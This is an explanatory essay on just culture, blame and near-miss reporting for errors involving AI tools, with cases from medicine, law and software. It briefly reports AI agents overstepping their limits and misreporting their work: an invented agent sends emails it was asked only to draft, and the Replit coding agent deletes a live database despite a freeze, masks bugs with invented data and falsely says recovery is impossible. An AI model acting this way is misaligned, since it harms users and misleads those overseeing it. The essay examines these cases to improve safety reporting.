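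Reason judges each act separately. Vaught said nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, and ECRI lists removing drugs by override among the at-risk habits of experienced nurses. Taking the wrong drug from a list was a human error. Failing to notice that the drug was a powder and that its cap carried a warning is harder to excuse. Many nurses would probably have stopped at that point, so she might fail the substitution test and fall into what Reason calls a grey area, "possible negligent error". Nothing suggests that she recognised the danger and went ahead anyway, so she was not reckless under Marx's scheme.

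The jury seems to have agreed about that and could still convict her, because criminal negligence requires only that a person *should* have seen a serious risk. Under just culture as Marx describes it, she would not have been prosecuted, though the hospital could fairly have stopped her giving drugs until it was satisfied that she was safe. But a hospital's policy does not bind a prosecutor, which is Dekker's point about who draws the line. The outcome also mattered more than Marx thinks it should. If a colleague had noticed the vial in time, Vaught's choices would have been the same, but it is hard to imagine that she would have been prosecuted.

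A hurried person accepted a plausible item from the automated cabinet. The cabinet was not an AI tool, but people who use AI tools will often make the same kind of mistake.

### Five cases

Nobody comes to lasting harm in these invented cases, but the verdicts would be the same if someone did.

A hospital doctor asks an AI tool for a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The tool suggests a dose that suits most adults but is too high for this patient, whose kidneys are failing. The doctor accepts it, but a pharmacist stops it. A manager then shows the same screen to ten other doctors without telling them about the error. Seven accept the dose, so the doctor should not be punished. The hospital should display the kidney results beside the suggested dose and check whether other patients have received too much.

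The verdict would be less clear if only two of the ten had accepted the dose. In the substitution test, Johnston asks whether a colleague would *probably* have acted differently, and eight of the ten did. But Reason also asks whether a competent colleague *could* have made the same error, and two of them did. Reason's wording is better for occasional slips, since everyone sometimes misses things that most people would catch. If the tool had suggested ten times the normal dose and all ten colleagues had refused it, the manager would need to ask about the doctor's training and workload before considering negligence.

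A junior lawyer files a court document drafted with AI without looking up the cases it cites, and two of them do not exist. A colleague notices, and the firm withdraws the document before the hearing. The firm's rules require lawyers to check every citation, but most of the team ignore the rule and the partners praise fast work. Under Reason's chart, her breach looks reckless if the rule was workable, whereas ECRI would ask whether she saw the danger. She should get coaching and no formal penalty, because the firm had in effect taught her that checking was optional. The partners should stop rewarding speed and start spot-checking citations. Marx warns that if a hospital declares a breach reckless and then takes no action, employees will treat its threats of discipline as empty. Once the firm enforces its rule, the next person to skip the check can expect discipline.

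If the lawyer had found an invented case in the tool's work that same week and still filed without checking, she would have been reckless, and that leniency should not apply. The firm's forgiveness also does not bind the courts. Judges have fined lawyers for invented citations since 2023, and they need not consider what a lawyer's colleagues usually do.

An accountant pastes a client's tax records into a public chatbot that his firm has banned. He learned in training a month earlier that the chatbot's maker might keep whatever users enter. The firm provides an approved tool, but he prefers the chatbot's writing style. The office network blocks the chatbot, so he uses it on his phone, which no one else on the team does. He should face discipline, perhaps a formal warning. He understood the risk, knew that his colleagues did not take it, and put his own convenience ahead of the client's privacy,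 all of which ECRI associates with recklessness. If the firm had offered no approved tool and half the team used the chatbot to meet their manager's deadlines, it would be fairer to coach him and give the team a tool they could use.

The firm still needs him to own up quickly, so that it can ask the chatbot's maker to delete the records. The firm could copy the FAA, which refuses to waive the penalty for a deliberate violation but does not use the person's own report as evidence. It could also impose a lighter penalty on someone who reports the same day.

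A nurse sees an AI warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nine of the ward's last ten warnings were false. She examines the patient, finds nothing wrong, records her reasons and dismisses the warning, which turns out to be correct. The next nurse notices the patient's decline in time. The first nurse needs neither punishment nor coaching, because her decision was sound given what she knew. If she had dismissed the warning without examining the patient, she would need coaching, and the hospital would also have to deal with the false alarms.

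In the EUROCONTROL issue, the law professor Federico Franchina asks whether air traffic controllers have a duty to follow an AI tool's suggestions, and whether they will be judged against those suggestions. A tool that is wrong nine times in ten makes a poor benchmark. Franchina also notes that the EU's draft AI law required the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to disregard the output, and few will dare to if every wrong override risks punishment. But whether an override is excusable depends on how reliable the tool is. If nine of the last ten warnings had been right, the nurse would need a better reason to disregard the next one than a single normal examination.

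Finally, suppose a software engineer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps, to tidy her company's files. It requests approval for each command, and she has approved 60 harmless ones that afternoon. The next command would delete a folder of live customer records, which has almost the same name as a test folder. She approves it, and colleagues restore the records from a backup. She should not be punished whether she misread the name (human error) or had stopped reading the requests (at-risk behaviour), which many engineers would have done well before the sixtieth.

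Marx recommends designing high-risk systems so that a single human error cannot directly cause a catastrophe. Here the company let an agent delete live records with one person's click. It should remove the agent's access to live data or require a second person to approve deletions. Discipline would be reasonable if the engineer had given the agent that access herself, knowing the rule against it and the reason for the rule, to avoid the effort of making a copy.

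### When nearly everyone trusts the tool

Under the substitution test, the verdicts on the dose and the deletion depend on what colleagues would have done. The test therefore measures usual practice, which may not be careful. Automation bias can affect a whole ward, and when most of its doctors have stopped checking the tool's output, each of them will pass the test.

There is a case for excusing a mistake that most competent peers would also have made. If seven of ten competent doctors accept a wrong dose from an AI tool, punishing the one whose patient it was does nothing about the other six. It makes more sense to examine the tool, the workload or the manager who set the workload. But the manager can use the same defence, since other managers would probably have trusted the maker's accuracy figures too, and the maker can reply that its competitors test their products no better. If everyone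 is excused because their peers would have done the same, this test does not identify anyone who must fix the problem.

A US appeals court dealt with a similar defence in 1932, in the case of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could lag behind what prudence required. The court made the owners liable without needing to punish the captains. Similarly, if many people make the same error with AI, that could excuse the employee while still obliging the organisation to pay for the damage and prevent the next one. Dekker's question about whose obligation it is leads to the same conclusion.

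Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, observe that the EU definition of just culture judges controllers against their training, but that controllers receive no formal training in AI. It will therefore be hard to blame controllers for errors involving AI, and responsibility shifts to the organisation. Baumgartner and Malakis conclude that just culture needs expanded guidance.

But an employer could exploit the definition by giving everyone a half-hour course on how AI makes mistakes and then treating each later lapse as a failure to apply the training. Training should count against an employee only if it enables people to catch the errors in question. A hospital could test this by giving trained staff drafts with known errors and measuring how many they catch. If most staff still miss the errors, having taken the course does not make an employee more blameworthy.

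### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest it can similarly absorb the blame, often despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, but the NTSB also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka,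 2025) describes another analysis of the crash, which identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and technological ones.

Aviation writers disagree about where blame will fall as AI spreads. Franchina expects liability to shift from operators to the organisations that design, deploy and maintain the technology. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan (2024) fears that pilots will instead face a double bind, in which they are easy to blame whether they ignore an AI tool's good advice or follow its bad advice. Certification could make this worse, because once a regulator has approved a tool as fit for purpose, people may assume that any failure was the human's fault. Kirwan also thinks it is disingenuous for a developer to insist that the human remains in charge when the tool heavily influences what that human does.

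Richards and colleagues give Kirwan some support. They examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. In about 45% of them, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it was fairly clear whom to ask for an explanation. Yet these cases made up only 33% of the incidents with a recorded response. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that the developer or deployer had volunteered. Some companies suggested that responsibility lay elsewhere. For example, when an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

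The same study also contains evidence against a simple version of Elish's argument. When a Tesla on Autopilot struck a parked police car in California, journalists blamed Tesla rather than the driver. The study cannot show how often operators take the blame, because only 48 of the incidents had any recorded response and nearly all the reports came from English-language media. News reports would also probably miss cases such as a clinic quietly disciplining a doctor over an AI-drafted note.

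The fear of punishment may affect a reporting scheme as much as punishment itself. Kirwan predicts that professionals who fear blame will agree with the AI whenever they are unsure, or will leave their reasoning out of their reports. In his example, a pilot admits to having considered that the AI might be right but preferring to rely on experience. That admission would help an analyst understand why people override the tool, but it could also hurt the pilot in court. An employer can promise not to use it in a disciplinary case, but keeping it from a prosecutor requires legal protection.

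## What does a near miss involving an AI recommendation look like?

People who work with AI tools may not know they have had a near miss to report, because few of their near misses feel like an escape. A near miss can consist of one deleted word. When two aircraft nearly collide, both crews remember it, so a pilot who leaves it out of a report at least knows there was something to report.

*Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose et al., 2025) sorts errors by whether they arise in the system's input or its output. For a near miss, what stopped the error matters just as much. If a nurse queried a wrong dose, the hospital's checks worked, but if the patient was unharmed only because they happened to skip the tablets, the checks failed.

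### Seven kinds of event

The most familiar near miss is a wrong output that the user catches. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records. One summary called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, "severe" when it was "moderate". Doctors often replace the valve in severe cases and monitor moderate ones, so the error could have led to the wrong treatment.

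Sometimes the AI's error is an omission. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. Of the rated drafts, 18% had omissions and 11.5% contained invented statements. When Hose and colleagues simulated 11 visits with an AI scribe, 83% of the 66 errors they found were omissions.

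A doctor who was in the room may remember something that an AI-written note leaves out, but someone reading an AI summary of a file they have never opened has no memory to check it against. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes the same problem in legal drafting, where nothing in a draft points to the precedent it lacks, so a lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often dropped patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients described, so doctors can at least learn to check for these.

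A near miss can also happen when a user ignores a correct output. In an invented example, an AI tool marks a faint wrist fracture on a child's X-ray. The emergency doctor takes it for a growth plate, the soft area near the end of a growing bone, and sends the child home. A radiologist sees the fracture the next morning and calls the family back. As with the sepsis warnings, the doctor had some reason to disregard the tool if it had raised many false alarms that week, though staff may regard the near miss as the doctor's mistake and nothing to do with AI. Williams describes appropriate use of a tool by how often people accept its correct outputs and how often they catch its wrong ones. A scheme that collected only wrong outputs would not show how often staff reject good advice, and its warnings might lead them to reject more.

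A near miss can happen when a correct alert is queued behind too many others. Suppose a bank's AI tool raises 300 fraud alerts in a morning, and one concerns a pensioner who is sending her savings to a stranger. The analyst works through them in order and reaches hers after four hours. The money is safe only because the receiving bank had frozen the stranger's account for an unrelated reason. The analyst wasn't careless, and the delay came from the number of alerts and the order in which they appeared. Nobody will report that if they think a near miss requires a wrong output.

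An AI scribe can write an accurate note but file it in the wrong patient's record. This can happen when a doctor starts the scribe for a new patient while the previous patient's record is still open. A receptionist preparing a referral notices the error because the note describes a pregnancy and the record belongs to a retired man. If both patients had been middle-aged men with back pain, probably nobody would have noticed. Both patients are at risk, because one record now has a false entry and the other has no entry for the visit. Staff have to correct both records.

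An AI agent may create a danger by acting without approval. A bookkeeper asks an agent to draft reminders for 60 unpaid invoices, and it starts sending them. She sees the first three in her sent folder and cuts off its access to her email. The three early reminders are a small embarrassment, but the more useful fact to report is that the agent could send emails when she had asked only for drafts.

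Finally, people sometimes act on a wrong output without causing harm. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London patient whose AI-generated medical record falsely stated that he had diabetes and suspected heart disease, and included a made-up hospital address. The health service invited him to a diabetic screening appointment, and he realised that something was wrong when he saw the notes. The error led only to an unnecessary screening invitation, but an unnecessary prescription could have made him ill. Although neither patient was harmed, this case is a more serious warning than the heart-valve summary because nobody stopped the error before it affected the patient's care.

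### When the AI catches a person's mistake

Suppose a tired doctor prescribes amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and an AI tool flags the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The AI made no error, but even a scheme set up to learn about AI errors should record the event. The doctor's slip is a near miss, and it may have a cause that the clinic can fix, such as a screen that hides the allergy list.

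The clinic also needs these cases to judge the tool fairly. If it hears about 20 wrong flags but never about the 30 dangerous prescriptions the tool caught, it may withdraw a tool that prevents more harm than it causes. The catches also show where doctors have come to depend on the tool. If they have stopped checking for allergies themselves, an outage or a bad update could hurt someone the same day.

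A clinic should count human mistakes caught by the tool separately from the tool's own errors. If it counted both as "events involving AI", a tool would look worse each time it caught a human mistake.

The main objection is that there would be too many reports, since prescribing software interrupts doctors constantly. But the software can log its own warnings, and staff need to report a catch only when they think the mistake would otherwise have gone through. They will often be guessing, because a pharmacist might have stopped the amoxicillin anyway.

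### How often do people catch AI errors?

In the Davis pilot, 19 of the 356 rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physicians thought could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the rated drafts were typical, the 31 physicians received about 400 drafts with such errors in two months. The pilot cannot show how many they would have caught in ordinary work, because they were looking for errors when they rated the drafts. In a separate sample of 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited, though some of those drafts may have needed no changes.

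To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know where the errors are. They can plant errors themselves, or they can check each draft against the facts and see which errors the user missed.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial that measured errors arising in real work. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to conventional discharge documents or ones that a language model had drafted for staff to review. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) covers an event where Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, gave the result of simulations with a planted error, in which physicians used AI-drafted replies to answer patients' messages. Outside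 medicine, researchers in *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts how far they agreed with an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Source | Error | How often people caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Yesil | Statement added to a discharge document without support | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Yesil | Abbreviation expanded into the wrong term | 6 of 22 (27%) |
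| Healthcare Innovation | Error in a drafted reply to a patient | 25% of physicians |
| *EduPanel* | False positive in a rating | 51% |
| *EduPanel* | False negative in a rating | 40% |

The discharge trial is the most informative of these because staff in one department, reviewing the same kind of document, caught three times as many added statements as wrongly expanded abbreviations. With only 22 errors of each type, the percentages are rough, but the gap is probably too wide to be chance. A doctor can recognise an added statement as something that never happened. A wrong expansion is harder to spot because it appears where the right one should be. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart-valve disease, and both are plausible in a medical record. A single catch rate for the whole tool would have been 55%, which would have hidden the difference between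 the two types of error.

The doctors may still have focused their attention sensibly, because the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as seriously consequential. A hospital could not have learned how many errors got through, or how serious they were, by counting edits. Staff edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which looks like diligent review, but they missed most of the wrong expansions.

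Studies that use planted errors may overstate how often people catch mistakes. About a quarter of the ratings that the *EduPanel* experts assessed were wrong, and the experts still caught only 44% of the errors overall. They also disputed 10% of the correct ratings. Errors in ordinary work are usually much rarer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI clinical notes, or about one sentence in 68. People find it hard to stay alert through that much correct text. But a doctor in a simulation has no real patient to worry about, and might read more carefully at work.

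Human review of AI output is worth doing, even though it misses a good deal. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That success may not carry over to language models, because speech recognition often turns a misheard word into nonsense, which is easier to spot than a plausible sentence. But *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in Kyoto in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Experts rated the AI drafts that doctors had edited above the unedited ones, and in most respects above documents that doctors had written without AI.

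The catch rate for AI scribes in everyday use is mostly unknown. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026. Only four of the studies were randomised trials, few audited accuracy, and almost none both tracked errors in real settings and graded the harm they could do. Williams finds a similar gap in law, where researchers have measured how often particular tools fail but not how likely lawyers are to notice.

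Asking users whether they check AI output is no substitute. In a US survey of 1,503 people, many said they do, for example by comparing it with other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). But people who honestly report checking can still miss most of the wrong abbreviations.

### What an earlier report could have contained

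In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers who had filed the brief and their firm $5,000. One of the fined lawyers, Steven Schwartz, said he had not known that ChatGPT could make cases up. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

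Other lawyers had probably run into the same fault and deleted the result. A useful report from one of them would have included the question they asked, the citation that came back, the legal database in which they failed to find it, and the fact that the chatbot answered that the case was real when asked. Schwartz most needed that last detail, because he had tried to check the citation by asking the chatbot, which could not verify it. Like TWA's pilots, he had no way to get a warning from someone who had already made the same mistake.

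The Avianca case became famous, but that one warning was not enough. A public database of AI hallucinations in court now lists more than 2,293 incidents, according to Williams. Lawyers who know that ChatGPT invents cases may still trust a specialised product. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African legal team that used a tool called Legal Genius AI, which produced non-existent case law for an urgent court filing although it had supposedly been trained on South African precedents. A near-miss report that named this product and noted the claim about its training would have helped that team more than another reminder that AI makes mistakes.

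To find out why such incidents happen, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database and used a language model to pick out those that occurred at work. They compared how each AI system had behaved with what workers in a survey wanted from AI for the same task, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "imaginative" and "practical". Of the 214 workplace incidents they could match to surveyed tasks, they attributed 179 (84%) to a mismatch between the two. In the legal sector the share was 97%, most often because the AI was imaginative when lawyers needed it to be practical.

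The 84% is less striking than it sounds because the most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and almost any wrong answer could count as imprecise. The language model also judged, from news stories, whether each incident would have happened without the mismatch. Two researchers agreed closely with its judgements on a sample, but they had only the same stories to go on. The approach does suggest that it is worth recording in a near-miss report what the user wanted the tool to do. A designer can learn more from "I needed a list of real cases and it wrote me a persuasive one" than from "the AI was wrong".

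The best-known example in software comes from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

Lemkin had already complained that the agent was masking bugs with invented data. If he or another user had earlier caught it making a harmless change during such a freeze, a good report would have included the instruction, the command the agent ran and its permissions. It would have shown that the freeze existed only as a sentence in a chat, and that nothing in the software prevented the agent from altering live data. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from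 live ones automatically, the same remedy that the harmless change would have pointed to.

The case also shows why such a report should include the system's logs. The agent's account was wrong about whether Lemkin's data could be recovered, and a user who believed it might have given up on the data.

### Why these events are harder to see than a near collision

Controllers and radar may record a near collision, but often only the user sees an AI error, and the text itself shows few signs of it. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* notes that nothing looked broken in the errors it describes. The word "severe" in the heart-valve summary was correctly spelled, grammatical and medically plausible, but it wasn't true of that patient.

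The correction takes seconds and, as with the deleted warfarin line, leaves no trace in the final record. The doctor may have forgotten it by lunchtime, or may remember it but not think of it as a safety event, because correcting drafts is part of the job.

If nobody corrects the error, it may not surface for weeks. Imperial College London's *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* calls these "silent errors" in health records. A false diagnosis of diabetes can sit in a record until it triggers an invitation, and meanwhile other doctors may copy it into letters. By then the clinic may have deleted the recording, and nobody may remember that AI wrote the entry. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) warns that if a clinician follows a wrong AI recommendation, the error may not come to light until much later and may never lead to a report.

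Hospital leaders often don't know whether an AI error has affected care. Pennic (2026) describes an ECRI survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance in hospitals. In the previous year, 31% had come across an incorrect or misleading AI output. Only 9% could confirm that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, but another 35% were unsure.

Software could recover some of what people overlook. Yesil recommends comparing each unedited draft with the final record to find the errors that got through. Simply counting changes would be misleading, since the average share of words that physicians changed in the Davis pilot ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and rewriting a sentence for style would count as much as deleting a wrong drug. The comparison would show that "severe" had become "moderate", but someone would still have to check the patient's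 chart to learn which was right. The doctor who made the change already knows and could explain it in a sentence.

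## How many near misses are reported, and why are the rest not?

If a group of clinics receives fewer reports about its AI scribe this year than last, the scribe may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading its drafts. The number of reports depends on how much the tool produces, how often it is wrong, how often people notice, and how often they report what they noticed:

**Reports = outputs × error rate × catch rate × reporting rate**

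**Errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The reporting rate is the share of noticed errors that people report. It does not appear in the second formula, so persuading staff to report more does not by itself stop any errors. Somebody has to use the reports to fix the tool or the way people work with it.

Suppose the clinics produce 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year and 2% of the drafts contain an error. Doctors catch 80% of these 2,000 errors and report 5% of their catches. The clinics receive 80 reports, and 400 errors get through. Any of the three changes in the table would reduce reports to 50.

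| What changes | Errors made | Errors caught | Reports | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 |
| The catch rate falls to 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| The error rate falls to 1.25% | 1,250 | 1,000 | 50 | 250 |
| The reporting rate falls to 3.125% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 50 | 400 |

A manager who sees only the reports cannot tell whether 250 errors got through in a year or 1,000. Reports can rise while patients become less safe. If a publicity campaign doubles the reporting rate to 10% while the catch rate falls to 50%, the clinics will receive 100 reports instead of 80, but 1,000 errors will get through instead of 400.

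The catch rate can also fall without anyone becoming careless. Suppose half of the 2,000 errors are invented drugs, of which doctors catch 95%, and half are omissions, of which they catch 65%, so they catch 80% overall. If an update to the scribe changes the mix to 500 invented drugs and 1,500 omissions, doctors who read as carefully as before will catch only 72.5% of the errors, and 550 will get through. A clinic therefore needs to remeasure the catch rate for each common type of error after an update.

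The formulas also leave out errors that a pharmacist or patient notices after the doctor has signed, and reports from people who mistake a correct output for a wrong one.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To find out whether doctors are still checking, the clinics could have software insert a known mistake into 200 of the year's 100,000 drafts and record whether the doctor corrects it before signing. Doctors who catch 80% of errors should find about 160 of the 200, and doctors who catch 50% should find about 100. Chance would usually change either count by no more than about 14, so the clinics could easily tell a better tool from worse checking. With only 20 planted errors, the expected counts would be about 16 and 10, and chance could mislead the clinics.

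Airport security services already test screeners like this. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

If doctors find about 160 of the planted errors, they are still checking, but reports may have fallen either because the scribe improved or because doctors grew tired of reporting. The clinics could count how many of the planted errors doctors reported, but they would expect eight reports if doctors still reported 5% of their catches and five if the rate had fallen to 3.125%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing a random sample of unedited drafts with recordings of the consultations would be more informative. In 5,000 drafts, a checker would expect to find about 100 errors if the scribe had not changed and about 62 if it had improved as much as in the table.

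With both measurements, the clinics can calculate the reporting rate. In the starting year, 2% of 100,000 drafts are wrong and doctors catch 80% of the wrong ones, which makes 1,600 catches. Dividing 80 reports by 1,600 catches gives a reporting rate of 5%.

A planted error that a doctor misses must never reach a patient, so the software has to remove it as soon as the doctor signs. Planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. If the clinics plant absurd drugs but the scribe's usual fault is leaving out test results, the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting too many would make doctors unusually alert, but 200 would add only a tenth to the errors they already see. Some staff will see the exercise as a trap. The clinics can reduce that suspicion by publishing only the overall result, because they do not need any one doctor's score to learn whether checking has weakened.

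### Measured reporting rates

The 5% in the example is close to the result of a study that measured detection and reporting together, though it covered prescribing errors by people, not by AI. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), reviewed 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney for prescribing errors and for evidence that staff had noticed them. They then searched the hospitals' incident systems for matching reports.

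They classed 539 of the errors as likely to harm a patient. Staff detected about 118 of these, or 22%, and reported about seven, or roughly 6% of those they detected. Because seven is a small number, the true reporting rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. Staff may have noticed some errors only after the patient had taken the drug, so the 22% may overstate how many they caught in time.

Most of the dangerous errors were missing from the incident systems because nobody had noticed them. Even if staff had reported every error they detected, the hospitals would have learned of 118 and still not known about the other 421. Westbrook and colleagues recommend searching electronic clinical records for errors, which does not require anyone to have noticed them first.

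The researchers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine. More than a quarter of the doses involved at least one error, and nobody reported any of the errors. Many were presumably minor, and reporting every one would have left nurses little time for patients.

Surveys give higher figures, partly because they count people instead of events. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a large hospital in Sichuan, China. In the previous year, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss, most often a mismatch in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Of those nurses, 30.8% had formally reported at least one. The share of near misses reported could be lower than 30.8%, since a nurse who saw ten and reported one counts as a reporter, or higher, since several nurses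 may have seen the same event and left one colleague to report it.

Comparable figures for AI tools are scarce. The doctors in Dai and colleagues' study commented on fewer than one in a hundred AI-drafted notes, but nobody can calculate a reporting rate from that without knowing how many of the notes were wrong and how many errors the doctors noticed.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

US government investigators have twice found that hospitals miss much of the actual harm to patients, which people might be expected to report more reliably than near misses. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm by reviewing the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained the same events. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture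 Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reporting systems had captured 14% of these events.

The HHS inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018, and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 harm events at 154 hospitals were absent from the hospitals' systems, and that investigators could not establish whether hospitals had captured another 16%. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

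The earlier figure, 86% of events missed, covered only incident reporting systems, while the later figure, 49%, also covered other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often found events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. They may therefore have become better at looking for harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it, though TechTarget treats the fall from 86% to 49% as an improvement in reporting.

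A smaller share of near misses than of harmful events is probably reported. As'ad notes that workload, fear and a poor reporting culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm.

### A high count can come from a good team

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a team of Harvard researchers studying medication errors in hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that across eight units, detected error rates were instead higher where nurses thought more highly of their manager and their unit.

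The association became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for the severity of patients' illness, which counts against the explanation that the best teams looked after the sickest patients. Another researcher, who did not know the units' error rates or survey results, then spent a couple of days with each unit. He found that nurses discussed mistakes openly on some units and kept quiet on others, depending largely on the manager. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units probably made no more errors than the rest but were more willing to reveal them.

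Eight units is a small sample, but Westbrook and colleagues found the same pattern with a method that did not rely on staff reporting their own errors. When the researchers checked records at two Sydney hospitals, the one with more incident reports had fewer errors. Two hospitals are too few to establish that more reports generally mean safer care, but the result shows why it would be a mistake to rank clinics by how few AI errors they report, since the top clinic might be the one where staff are afraid to report them.

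### National counts

England's LFPSE system receives more than 800,000 records every three months. The table gives the counts from NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 and from the edition for the following quarter.

| Type of event | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 829,985 (97.01%) | 804,069 (96.96%) |
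| Good care | 11,888 (1.39%) | 11,381 (1.37%) |
| Risk | 8,746 (1.02%) | 9,230 (1.11%) |
| Outcome of concern | 4,916 (0.57%) | 4,620 (0.56%) |
| **Total** | **855,535** | **829,300** |

LFPSE counts near misses as incidents, so the 1% recorded as risks is not the share of near misses. A risk is closer to a hazard, such as an AI scribe's tendency to add relatives' drugs to the patient's own list. Staff recorded about 95 incidents for every risk in the last quarter of 2025. If they report problems with AI tools the same way, they will sometimes describe one wrong note without mentioning that the tool keeps making the same error.

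The harm grades do not show the number of near misses either. Staff graded 64% of incidents as causing no physical harm, but that group includes both errors that somebody stopped and errors that reached the patient without causing harm.

NHS England also publishes a "recording rate", which for most hospitals is the number of recorded incidents per 1,000 days that patients spent in a bed. The rate adjusts for a hospital's size but does not measure what share of noticed events its staff recorded. At general hospital trusts, it ranged from 13 to 202 in the last quarter of 2025. Care at one trust is unlikely to have been 15 times as dangerous as at another. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate may reflect a more open culture.

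Family doctors recorded few incidents. Only 560 of England's 6,255 general practices recorded any in that quarter, and they recorded 1,589 between them. The deleted warfarin line would belong to this part of the health service if the doctor with the knee patient worked in England.

Aviation's much older scheme has the same limitation. The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to measure trends or how common different events are. Some people have never heard of the scheme, motivation varies between occupations, and people are more likely to report events that seem serious. The waiver of penalties also distorts the mix, since it may motivate a pilot who has broken an altitude restriction but not a flight attendant who has noticed a stiff door handle. The growth in ASRS's intake from hundreds of reports a month to thousands is therefore not evidence that flying became more dangerous. The FAA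 still considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards, which does not require a representative sample.

### Many events do not seem worth reporting

Many people don't report an event because they don't recognize it as reportable, although fear gets most of the attention as a reason for silence. In the 2012 study by HHS OIG, hospital administrators said that staff had not perceived 61% of all the harm events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. In the later study, staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases. Administrators may prefer that explanation to admitting that their staff are frightened, so the percentages could overstate how often it applies, but they are still large.

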